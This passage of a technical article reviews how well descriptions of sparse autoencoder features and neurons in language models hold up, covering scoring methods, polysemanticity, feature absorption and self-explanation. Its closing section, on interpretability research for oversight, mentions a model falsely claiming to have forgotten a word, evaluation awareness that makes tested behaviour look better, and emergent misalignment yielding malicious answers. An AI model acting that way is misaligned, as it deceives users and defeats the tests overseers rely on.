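Detection fails for these features because it needs inactive passages. If firings were independent, even a feature that fires on one token in ten would be inactive throughout only 3% of 32-token passages. A feature that fires on 99% of tokens has practically no inactive passages. For that feature, the worthless description "any text" would have perfect recall and 99% precision at the level of tokens.

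If such a feature represents anything, it must do so through variation in its activation strength. The explainer should therefore see both weak and strong activations and describe how they differ. Simulation on random text, or the ordering task, can then test the explanation. A study that relies on detection will either omit these features or report scores for them that mean very little.

### Whether accuracy falls at both ends

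These findings do not establish that descriptions are poor for very rare and very frequent features and good for those in between. At the frequent end, the small gap that Zhang and Wang found is associated with dominance and remains when firing rates are equal.

Their study does not cover rare features, because it required a feature to fire in 80 of about 1,600 sequences. If firings are independent, a feature must fire on about one token in 310 to meet that requirement. In the larger Gemma dictionary, 30% of features fired on fewer than one token in 50,000, which is less than 1/160 of that rate. Even the least dominant quarter therefore consists of features that are common by the standards of that dictionary, so its higher scores are not evidence that rare features are easy to explain.

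The best-supported findings about rare features concern missing texts and missing features. To test separately whether rare features get worse descriptions even when an explainer has enough examples, researchers could take features with a wide range of firing rates from one layer and give the explainer ten examples of each. They would also have it describe the common features a second time, with 40 examples of each.

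Suppose common features score 0.78 with 40 examples and 0.74 with ten, while rare features score 0.66 with ten. The shortage of examples would account for 0.04 of the 0.12 difference between 0.78 and 0.66. The other 0.08 would come from something else about rare features, such as greater dependence on context, and collecting more text would not remove it. If rare features also scored 0.74 with ten examples, a larger corpus would be enough to close the gap.

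## Recognising features with several meanings

More examples may not help an explainer if a feature fires on unrelated things. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages, 700 about court cases and 300 about knitting, so the description "court cases" has a recall of 70%. Suppose also that the share of court passages in each decile, from the strongest activations to the weakest, is 100, 100, 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 30 and 20%. A test of only the top three deciles would measure a recall of 100%, while recall in the bottom decile is 20%.

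Testing every decile reveals the gap, but the overall score can still be high. If the scorer rejects 99% of random inactive passages, the description that leaves out knitting has a balanced accuracy of about 0.85, well above the median detection score of 0.74 for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. A vaguer description, such as "specialised terminology", might fit 90% of the activating passages and 30% of the inactive ones, which would give it a lower balanced accuracy of 0.80.

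"Court cases or knitting" would be better than both. But an explainer's instructions can discourage such an answer. In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues ask for short interpretations and forbid lists of possible ones. The aim of this rule may be to prevent hedging, but it could also stop the explainer from naming two meanings.

### Which examples the explainer sees

An explainer that sees only the invented feature's strongest activations cannot learn that the feature also responds to knitting. If it sees randomly chosen activating passages instead, the chance that all of them are about court cases is 17% for five passages and 3% for ten. Among 40 passages, about 12 would be about knitting, so the explainer would have to name both topics or look for something they share.

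The "buffer" and "leftovers" features described earlier show that a wider sample can help or hurt. Paulo and colleagues found that it helped a little across more than 500 features. Descriptions based on the strongest examples had median scores of 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.72 on detection, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for those based on examples from the whole range. These medians may understate the drawbacks of overly broad descriptions, because the tests used random inactive passages.

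Each feature is therefore worth describing twice, once from its strongest examples and once from examples across its whole activation range. If the first description is much less accurate in the lower deciles and the second is vague, the feature may have another meaning that appears mostly at weaker activations.

### Separating a bad description from a bad feature

FADE, the evaluation method of Puri and colleagues, uses four measures to find out how a description and a feature fail to match. For Clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score compares their activations *a*_c with the activations *a*_n of random natural texts:

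$$\text{Clarity} = \big|\,2P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the calculation drops the partial matches. Purity uses these ratings too, but penalises strong activations on texts that do not express the concept. It is the average precision over all activation thresholds *j*, where *p* is precision and *r* is recall:

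$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Faithfulness measures how much more often the model writes about the concept when researchers alter the feature. *R*₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and *R*_max is the highest share under any alteration. The score is (*R*_max − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀), or zero if that is negative.

Different failures produce different patterns of scores. The feature for "under someone's belt", when labelled "belt", has high Responsiveness and Purity but low Clarity, because most sentences about belts don't activate it. Another feature has a description that captures its main concept, but its Purity is low because other things also activate the feature. Puri and colleagues interpret this as a clear case of polysemanticity.

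Such a feature may still be describable despite its low Purity, however. FADE allows a feature to have several unrelated meanings as long as the description covers them all, so adding the missing meaning would raise the score. Purity can also be high when the description omits a meaning that appears mainly at weak activations. If every court passage activates the invented feature, "court cases" has a Purity of 0.70 when 30% of the activating passages at every strength are about knitting. With the deciles given above, the overall share of knitting passages is the same, but Purity is about 0.95.

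Puri and colleagues applied FADE to about 1,000 features at a time in Gemma 2 2B, using their own descriptions based on strong activations:

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16,000 features, layer 20 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, layer 20 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neurons, layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neurons, layer 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
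| Neurons, layer 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Neurons, layer 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

All three scores were lower for the larger dictionary, and Clarity fell the most. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 2 9B, where the median detection score was 0.70 with 16,000 features and 0.74 with 131,000. Both results could be right, because larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. A description of a narrower feature is more likely to be too broad, which lowers Clarity but has little effect on detection when the inactive passages are random. However, the comparison by Puri and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger SAE also had more active features per token (114 against 71).

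For neurons, the scores were lowest in the middle of the model. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 neurons from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic. They had tuned their method on layer 20, which may partly explain why that layer scored highest, but not why layer 12 scored lower than layers 3 and 25.

Simulation scores did not reveal this kind of error. Puri and colleagues looked at the 10% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose existing descriptions had the highest simulation scores. Clarity and Responsiveness were only marginally better than for the full sample, and Purity was worse.

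### Writing several descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that writes five descriptions of each feature. It collects 1,000 text excerpts whose average activations are in the top 1% and turns each into a vector with an embedding model. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups, and a language model describes each group based on the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. If the five descriptions are similar, the feature probably has one meaning. OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it separate descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

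To test a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than a random text does. For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. Some of this gain comes from having five attempts. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions between neurons, the five averaged 0.52, but the best of them scored 0.65. Unshuffled, the five averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.

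SAE features showed no clear gain. The best of five descriptions scored 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.54 in Gemma 2 2B, while the combined descriptions of Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored 0.57 and 0.58. The paper concludes that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than SAE features. However, its formula counts ties as failures, which puts sparse features at a disadvantage, as in the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. This could explain why the five descriptions averaged 0.43 in Gemma, below chance.

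None of these scores shows whether the five descriptions together account for everything on which the feature fires. If *F* is the set of activating texts and *E*₁ to *E*ₖ are the sets that fit each description, this coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap (E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_k)|}{|F|}$$

For the invented feature, coverage is 70% with "court cases" alone and 100% with both topics. Each description's precision still needs a separate check, because a long enough list of vague descriptions would cover any feature.

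The *SAGE* agent also starts with several hypotheses, but tests each one. A language model, GPT-5 in the experiments, reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another text. If it accepts several hypotheses that don't overlap, the final description includes them all.

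The experiments compared SAGE with descriptions that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass, using four layers in each of three models. On average across the 12 layers, SAGE raised the accuracy of texts written to activate the feature from 0.30 to 0.59, but raised accuracy at predicting activations on held-out text only from 0.64 to 0.71. Results for single layers are very uncertain because each layer had only ten features.

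SAGE's published examples suggest that much of the gain comes from narrowing descriptions that were too broad. One feature was labelled as negative contractions ending in "n't", but SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature fires on locks in program code but not on door locks. The paper presents it as polysemantic, though it could equally have a single meaning with a clear boundary. SAGE may also miss a second meaning that is absent from the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly, since its first hypotheses all come from those texts.

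### Feature splitting and absorption

A description can also be wrong because of how the SAE divides a concept among its features. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for words starting with L in Gemma 2 2B, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. "Starts with L" is a sensible description of either feature, but too broad.

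One test for splitting trains classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from only *k* SAE features. If allowing one more feature raises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by more than 0.03, that feature is counted as part of a split. For L, F1 rose sharply when the classifier used two features instead of one, while for N it hardly changed.

Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which activates a separate feature. The direction of the "short" feature includes a component for "starts with S". When they set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect.

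The sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement. Let **p** and **c** be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". Representing "short" with both features takes two activations of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature with direction (**p** + **c**)/√2 rebuilds the same vector with one activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an artificial example. One concept was present in 25% of samples, and a narrower one in 5%, always together with the first. The SAE's feature for the broad concept fired only when the narrow one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the samples containing the broad concept.

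An explainer that reads only activating passages has no evidence of these gaps. It would describe the first feature as "words starting with S", and few random inactive passages would contain "short" and so reveal the error. The description "the word 'short'" would correctly predict when the other feature fires but omit its role in spelling. A feature for deception could similarly fail to fire on one kind of deception that has its own feature.

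Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs and had no obvious pattern by layer. They could not measure it after layer 17 of 26, because the model has moved the spelling information to a later token by that point. Their figures are probably too low because they count only cases where a single other feature clearly takes over.

Making an SAE less sparse creates the opposite problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that, with about 640 active features per token, the main feature for a given first letter responded to an average of 8.9 letters, firing on at least half of the tokens that began with each. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that a stricter limit on polysemanticity worsens either sparsity or reconstruction. Better training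 on the usual objective alone is therefore unlikely to remove features with several meanings. Studies that count these features should state how sparse their SAE is.

### Telling an abstract feature from a polysemantic one

An abstract feature can look polysemantic because its examples come from many topics. A feature for broken promises might fire on passages about marriage, politics and building work, which an embedding model would put in separate clusters. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes an existing score for image features that measures how similar the activating images are according to an outside encoder. A text version of this score could be low for both abstract and polysemantic features. High nonlocality doesn't distinguish them either, since each of two unrelated meanings may depend on a whole passage.

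New texts can separate the two cases. Suppose an explainer suggests that court cases and knitting patterns have something in common, namely instructions that somebody must follow exactly. The two interpretations predict different activation rates, shown here with invented numbers:

| New texts | One abstract meaning | Two separate topics |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for assembling furniture or taking medicine | 80% | 2% |
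| Court cases and knitting, without instructions | 5% | 80% |

A procedure based on this comparison could run as follows:

1. Collect activating passages from every decile and from different documents. About 60 passages give a 95% chance of at least three examples of a meaning that accounts for a tenth of the activating passages.
2. Cluster the passages and describe each cluster separately. Then have an explainer propose one description that fits all of them.
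3. Write texts that fit the shared description but belong to none of the clusters, and texts on the clusters' topics that lack the shared meaning. Include ordinary examples from each cluster for comparison, since even a good feature misses some texts.
4. If only the first kind of text activates the feature, keep the shared description. If only the second kind does, list the separate meanings and report their coverage.
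5. If the shared description fails only on a few specific words or cases, check whether another feature fires there. Setting that feature to zero can show whether it has absorbed the concept.
6. If neither kind of text activates the feature reliably, amplify it and look at the output. Unrelated passages may activate an output feature that has one simple effect, as with the "reputation" feature.

Step 4 can give mixed results because a feature can have one abstract meaning and also fire on an unrelated word. The description should then include both, and the validation should record the feature as polysemantic.

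## Checking whether self-explanation has the same weak spots

Many of the difficulties described so far come from the texts an explainer reads, which may be too few, too short, or limited to one of a feature's meanings. In self-explanation, the model receives the feature's direction and no activating texts, so it could fail on different features. If it does, comparing the two kinds of description would expose errors that neither shows alone.

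### Self-explanation without training

Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted a 2024 method called SelfIE, in which an untrained model describes its own activations. To choose the scale of the inserted direction automatically, they took two measurements at each candidate value. Self-similarity is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the residual stream in layer 16, at the last token of the prompt. It rises once the model picks up the feature, but it keeps rising after the definitions have become generic. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. It often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, where many of the best definitions are. After normalising both, they combined them:

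$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\cdot\text{self-similarity}(x) - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}(x)$$

where *x* is the scale and α is a weight that they did not tune much.

They tried this on features from layer 6 of Gemma 2B, with 32 definitions of each feature at scales from 0 to 200. A Llama model judged that the definitions agreed with Neuronpedia's label about half of the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues then examined 100 of the disagreements by hand. They marked them twice, because a definition such as the broader meaning of "compile" can count as right or wrong for a feature that fires on the word:

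| Verdict on 100 disagreements | Lenient marking | Strict marking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the existing label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 35 | 39 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Under strict marking, the self-explanation was right for 59 features and the label for 60, so a mismatch with the label was no evidence against the self-explanation. In 41 cases exactly one of the two was right, which supports reading both. Such cases would be less common in a random sample, because the judge had reported a disagreement for every feature here. The labels were also weak by current standards, because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few strong activations.

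These results don't give a failure rate for all features, because Kharlapenko and colleagues first removed those whose self-similarity stayed low at every scale. Low self-similarity often means that the method cannot explain a feature, but the filter removes some features it can explain and keeps some it can't. Average self-similarity also differs between layers, so a single cut-off for the whole model would remove more features from some layers than from others, which could create or hide an effect of depth.

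The untrained method is most clearly weak on features tied to exact words or letters, such as "Char". Yet Kharlapenko and colleagues show usable definitions for features that respond to opposites, analogies and romantic pairs. They picked these examples, so we can't infer a success rate from them, but the examples are evidence against the belief that abstract features are always harder to explain.

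### Training on machine-written labels

Li and colleagues removed much of the guesswork by fine-tuning. They insert a feature's direction **v** where a word would enter the model, and train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label *E*. The loss is the average surprisal of the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v},\ell}\big[\log p(E \mid \mathbf{v}, \ell)\big]$$

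where ℓ is the layer. The 1,550 test features come from 31 of the 32 layers, because Neuronpedia had none for layer 3. The table compares the trained model with two baselines. One copies the label of the training feature whose direction is most similar. The other is SelfIE with the best of five scales, chosen with hindsight. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Description | Agreement with the existing label | Simulation score |
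|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained self-explanation | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The existing label | 100 | 43.3 |

Of the two baselines, copied labels agree better with the reference labels than the untrained model's definitions do, but they predict activations slightly worse. This is likely because copied labels share the vocabulary and level of detail of Neuronpedia's labels, and the judge scores that resemblance higher. Style may therefore account for some of the trained model's 36-point lead over the untrained model in agreement.

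The 58.5 for copying also shows how much neighbouring features in the training set help in describing the test features. The training set contains well over 100,000 features per layer, so most test features probably have close neighbours in it. The description of a feature without close neighbours could be worse than the average suggests.

The trained model scored slightly higher on simulation than the labels it learned from. This is possible if the label errors are random. When one feature for contrasts has a wrong label and 20 similar ones have right labels, a model that learns the general pattern will describe all 21 correctly. But training cannot correct a mistake that most of the labels share. Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so the simulation score is not a fully independent check.

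The same recipe did much worse on Gemma 2 9B, so the score of 76 from one model is a poor guide to how well it will work on another. A trained copy of the base model scored 43.5 for agreement, and a trained copy of the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. Copying the most similar feature's label scored 32.4, and untrained self-explanation scored 24.1. The labels could be worse, the features harder to explain, or the base model less able to learn the task. Simulation scores would have helped to tell these possibilities apart, but Li and colleagues give none for Gemma.

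Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own internals, because trained copies of a model usually explain it better than other trained models do. On SAE features the advantage is modest. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 for agreement, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 after its activations were first aligned with the target model's. The 70B model also matched the target model's own copy on simulation, at 45.2. The gap was much wider for whole activations, where the simulation scores were 49.7 for the model's own copy, 33.8 for the 70B model and 21.1 for Qwen. So an explainer can do well on SAE features largely by learning which directions go with which labels.

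### What 100 zero scores can reveal

GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for the agreement scores. One person compared 100 pairs of descriptions and agreed with the judge on 64, counting shared ties as agreement, and preferred the opposite description on only three. The judge is therefore usable for averages, though it often draws finer distinctions than a person would.

Li and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that scored zero and attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor reference labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge, and 18% to features that fire on fewer than 0.001% of tokens. The remaining 27% were other errors by the explainer (the paper's text also gives 27.7%).

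It would be easy to read the 18% as a failure rate for rare features, but it is the share of failures that involve a rare feature. If *R* means that a feature is rare and *Z* that its description scored zero, the failure rate for rare features is

$$P(Z\mid R) = \frac{P(R\mid Z)\,P(Z)}{P(R)} = 0.18\times\frac{P(Z)}{P(R)}$$

Li and colleagues report neither *P*(*Z*) nor *P*(*R*). Suppose that 200 of the 1,550 descriptions scored zero, so that 36 of the failures involve rare features. The failure rate for rare features then depends on how many there were in the test set:

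| Rare features in the test set | Failure rate for rare features | Failure rate for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (5%) | 46% | 11% |
| 279 (18%) | 13% | 13% |
| 465 (30%) | 8% | 15% |

Without knowing how common rare features are overall, the 18% is compatible with a severe effect of rarity, no effect or a reversed one. Firing counts from Gemma 2 9B give a rough estimate: in the larger dictionary, about 14 to 18% of the features that fired at all fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, which is twice the cut-off Li and colleagues used. If Llama's features were similar, fewer than 18% would be rare, so rare features would be over-represented among the failures. But the two sets of SAEs may differ, and with 100 cases the 18% has a 95% interval of about 12 to 27%.

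The categories also hide some of the effect of rarity because they assign each failure only one cause. A failure on a rare feature with a wrong label may therefore be counted under wrong labels. Rare features are likely to have more wrong labels, since the model that wrote the labels had fewer examples to read.

A further limit is that Li and colleagues inspected only failures. They found right descriptions that had scored zero, and concluded that the scores may understate the explainer's accuracy. They did not look for wrong descriptions that had scored well because the label contained the same error. Suppose that a match means both descriptions are right or both are wrong, and that a mismatch means at most one is right. If *A* is the share of matches and *L* the share of right labels, the explainer's accuracy must satisfy

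$$\max(0,\ A+L-1)\ \le\ \text{accuracy}\ \le\ 1-|A-L|$$

With 76% of explanations matching their labels and 70% of the labels right, the accuracy of the explanations could be anywhere from 46% to 94%. Narrowing this range requires checking a sample of the matches as well as the mismatches.

### Whether rarity should matter less

There is good reason to think rarity harms self-explanation less than auto-interpretation. A trained explainer doesn't need texts that activate the feature, so it can be given a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens as easily as one that fires once in a hundred. It can also use similarities between the rare feature's direction and the directions of better-understood features.

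The opposing argument is that the shortage of texts causes problems earlier. Auto-interpretation had few examples of each rare feature when it wrote the training labels. The SAE also learns a rare feature's direction from few tokens, so the direction may be imprecise. An explainer that relies on similar features may also describe a rare feature by the meaning they share, such as writing "toxic chemicals" for a feature that fires on one particular poison.

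Li and colleagues attribute the failures on rare features to too few examples. Since their explainer sees no examples when it writes a description, the shortage must have affected the training labels, the reference label, the feature's direction, or the researchers' own attempt to see what the feature responds to. If only the reference label was wrong, the explainer's description may have been right. A fair test would start with rare features that are easy to label using a very large corpus, then compare self-explanation with auto-interpretation from three, ten and forty passages. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison or reported scores by firing rate.

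The closest available evidence is from *SAEVerbalizer*, which fine-tunes Gemma 3 models to describe features and measures how often the descriptions agree with screened Neuronpedia labels. It uses Matryoshka SAEs, whose training prioritizes the features with the lowest index numbers. These features are probably more general than the rest, and may fire more often. In a dictionary of 262,000 features, the explainer agreed with 80.5% of labels for low-index features and 56.1% for features from the whole dictionary. In a dictionary of 65,000, the order reversed, with 56.5% agreement for low-index features and 65.9% for features from the whole dictionary. Each test used 200 low-index features, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Because the order reversed and index number is only a loose indicator of firing rate, these results support neither argument.

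Better training labels would weaken the argument that self-explanation inherits the errors of auto-interpretation, and not many would be needed. Li and colleagues' explainer reached 71% of its final agreement score with 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set. In *SAEVerbalizer*, 1,500 examples raised agreement on the whole-dictionary test from 1.2% to 41.3%, and 48,000 raised it to 56.1%. People could check about a thousand labels by hand, including some for rare features from a very large corpus.

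Training also made the scale of the inserted direction less of a problem. *SAEVerbalizer* adjusts each direction to the size of the activations around it, then multiplies it by a strength. Agreement stayed between 53% and 56% for strengths from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 16% at 0.01. The training and testing strengths always matched, so this does not show that an explainer would work at an unfamiliar strength.

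### Labels that are too abstract

Some existing labels describe a word-bound feature in much more general terms than it deserves. These cases come from *SAEExplainer* and *SAEVerbalizer*, where a trained explainer was more specific:

| What seems to activate the feature | Existing label | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| "Hates" in film titles | Third-person verbs ending in "-s" | Film titles that include "Hates" |
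| Code in the Dart programming language | Coding syntax and web development | The Dart language and its core library |
| The word "forever" | Lasting, enduring and eternal states | "Forever" |
| The word "lively" | Energetic social activities and atmospheres | Lively atmosphere |

A stronger labelling model does not prevent this, since GPT-5 wrote the label about verbs. In the published examples, a text written from that label did not activate the feature, while a text full of film titles containing "Hates" activated it about four times as strongly as anything in Neuronpedia's records. Like any test with generated text, this does not show that the specific description is complete.

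The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their methods, so they don't show how often such cases occur. *SAEVerbalizer* does include an audit of 200 randomly chosen features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155, the strongest examples showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones. The audit does not report how many of the 22 inaccurate labels were too abstract.

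An explainer trained only to imitate labels would learn this habit along with everything else. *SAEExplainer* tries to correct it by rewarding descriptions that activate the feature:

1. Fine-tune the explainer on Neuronpedia labels.
2. For each new feature, have it write six candidate descriptions. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
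3. Train the explainer to prefer the best candidate to a weaker one, then repeat the second and third steps.

On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of new texts written from the resulting descriptions activated the feature, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels. A text counted as activating the feature if it reached half of the highest recorded activation.

The reward measures only precision, so it favours narrow descriptions that name strong triggers. *SAEExplainer* reports a sign of this bias. When the explainer chose among more candidates, its descriptions activated the features more reliably but matched the features' effects on the output less well. For a feature that responds to broken promises in general, a description that names the words "betrayed" and "liar" could earn a higher reward than the correct one. Training would then fix overly abstract labels for features tied to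 specific words, but make descriptions of abstract features too concrete.

The second stage of training also leaves out any feature for which none of the six candidates produces an activation above a threshold. Features that the explainer cannot yet describe are the most likely to fail this test, so the explainer gets little training on them.

### Scores by layer

*SAEExplainer* offers the most direct evidence on whether the two approaches share weak spots, because it applies the same test to several kinds of description in the same layers. One of its comparisons is with activation oracles, models that answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced these. The table gives the percentage of generated texts that activated the feature, with 300 features per layer:

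| Model and layers | Neuronpedia's default labels | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Activation oracle | *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layers 20 and 31 | 21.0, 27.8 | 40.0, 49.4 | 20.3, 27.0 | 46.1, 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 and 25 | 33.9, 27.9 | 55.7, 49.7 | 31.2, 21.8 | 58.4, 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layers 10 and 22 | 37.6, 16.2 | 44.4, 18.8 | 29.7, 10.2 | 53.6, 26.6 |

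In each model, all four kinds of description do better in the same layer. Their scores fall sharply with depth in Gemma 2 27B but rise in Gemma 2 9B, so early layers do not do better in general. Inherited label errors could explain why *SAEExplainer* follows Neuronpedia's default labels, but not why Claude's labels follow the same pattern. More likely, some layers have more features that are hard to describe by any method, or that fire unreliably even on suitable texts. Either would lower scores on the test.

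The activation oracle's low scores may partly reflect a lack of training on SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding them, but got mixed results and decided the added complexity was not worthwhile.

*SAEExplainer* tests descriptions of features at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. The descriptions were best 30% of the way through the model and dipped at 50%. At 70% and 90% they again predicted well which texts activate a feature, with more than 80% passing the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Scores on the output test kept falling and were lowest at 90%. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that intervention scores rise with depth, but their descriptions were written from the features' effects, while *SAEExplainer* rewards descriptions only for naming what activates a feature. Late features may have effects that are easy to describe, but this training doesn't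 reward describing them.

*SAEVerbalizer* shows a steadier decline. With equal amounts of training data, agreement in Gemma 3 27B fell from 49% in layer 16 to 40% in layer 31, 37% in layer 40 and 20% in layer 53. The method is a plausible cause in this case, because it inserts each direction at the layer it came from and trains only later layers. An explainer for layer 53 therefore has few layers left in which to turn the direction into words. Each layer also has a different SAE. Inserting the layer-53 directions near the start of the model would show whether the features are hard to explain or the explainer has too few layers.

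Li and colleagues insert every feature at the start, which avoids this problem. Their explainer also hardly uses the layer number. When they removed it from the prompt or gave a false one, about three quarters of the tokens in the descriptions stayed the same. Their test set would be well suited to measuring an effect of depth, but they report only the average over all layers. The published standard error of 0.9 implies that the scores of single features have a standard deviation of about 35 points. The margin of error would therefore be 10 points for a layer's average over 50 features and 3 points for the average over a third of the layers.

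No study discussed here reports the accuracy of self-explanations by abstractness. Anyone with Li and colleagues' descriptions could calculate nonlocality for the same 1,550 features and compare it with the accuracy of the descriptions.

### Several meanings in one direction

A feature with several unrelated meanings is still hard to explain without texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, the screening rejects labels that mix unrelated meanings, so the explainer gets almost no training in listing them. Its answers are also limited to 15 tokens. The 56% agreement applies to the minority of features that pass the screening, and the audit suggests that most features in at least one layer would fail it.

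An experiment that combined two features suggests one way self-explanation could go wrong. When the researchers inserted the directions for river names and for overflowing together, the explainer wrote "river overflow". The directions for enthusiasm and for coffee produced "love of coffee". These are sensible descriptions of combined features. But a single feature that fires on river names in some texts and on overflowing sinks in others could have a direction much like the first combination. "River overflow" would then be a specific and plausible explanation, even though the feature might rarely fire on texts about rivers overflowing.

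Auto-interpretation might label the same feature "river names", and the disagreement between the two descriptions would be a reason to look for a second meaning.

### False claims without reference labels

One way to avoid bad labels is to train without any. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this for whole activations. One copy of the model turns an activation **h** into a text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the reconstruction error

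$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid \mathbf{h})}\big\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z)\big\rVert^2$$

where *V* writes the text *z* and *R* rebuilds the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the work, explains that nobody can check the accuracy of such a text directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Successful reconstruction takes the place of that check.

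Reconstruction can succeed even when part of the explanation is false. Suppose the model is reading about a ferry accident in Norway, and the explanation says Denmark. The rebuilt activation may be almost as close to the original as it would be with the right country, so training would do little to remove the error. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) summarises findings by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that explanations make false claims about what the model was reading, and that the rate does not fall with training. Claims about the general theme are correct more often than specific ones.

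This pattern could mislead someone who expects abstract descriptions to be less reliable. A general claim is true of more texts than a specific one, so it is more likely to be right even if the explainer knows no more about the theme than about the details. For example, "an accident at sea" is a safer guess than "a ferry accident in Denmark", but it tells the reader less. A fair comparison needs a baseline for each claim, such as how often it would be true of a random text. The results also concern whole activations in context, which contain many features at once, so they may not apply to single features.

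Munigety also reports that claims are more reliable when they recur at neighbouring tokens. A single SAE direction has no neighbouring tokens, but an overseer could ask for its description many times, with different prompts and insertion strengths, and see which claims recur. Variation between the answers would be a useful warning, especially since *SAEVerbalizer*, citing 2025 work by Jack Lindsey, describes models' untrained ability to identify inserted concepts as unreliable and sensitive to how researchers elicit it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a trained explainer that has learned to call every Dart feature "web development" will do so at every strength.

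## Judging whether goal-relevant features resemble the hard cases

Nobody knows how often descriptions of goal-relevant features are right, because there is no list of such features to sample from at random. There are only case studies of features connected with deception, malice or evaluation awareness (internal signs that a model is treating its situation as a test). Evaluation awareness matters here, though it isn't a goal, because if a model behaves better in tests, the tests don't show how it would otherwise behave.

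### How researchers found the features

Templeton and colleagues had up to 34 million features to search, so they began with prompts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text about the concept they wanted, listed the most active features, and used machine-written labels to judge each one quickly. Many of these features responded to punctuation or particular words. To exclude them, the researchers used sets of prompts, some written by Claude, and kept features that were active on every prompt in one set but inactive on a contrasting set. Searches like this found features labelled as treacherous turns, biding one's time, manipulation and secrecy.

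Researchers found one useful feature by watching the model's behaviour, and a search of the labels for "deception" would probably have missed it. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. A feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. Amplifying the feature made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it.

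Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from a change in behaviour. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and used it as follows:

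1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that bring out the misalignment. Keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rises most with fine-tuning. A feature's number is its rank in this list.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the 40 features that make its answers most misaligned.
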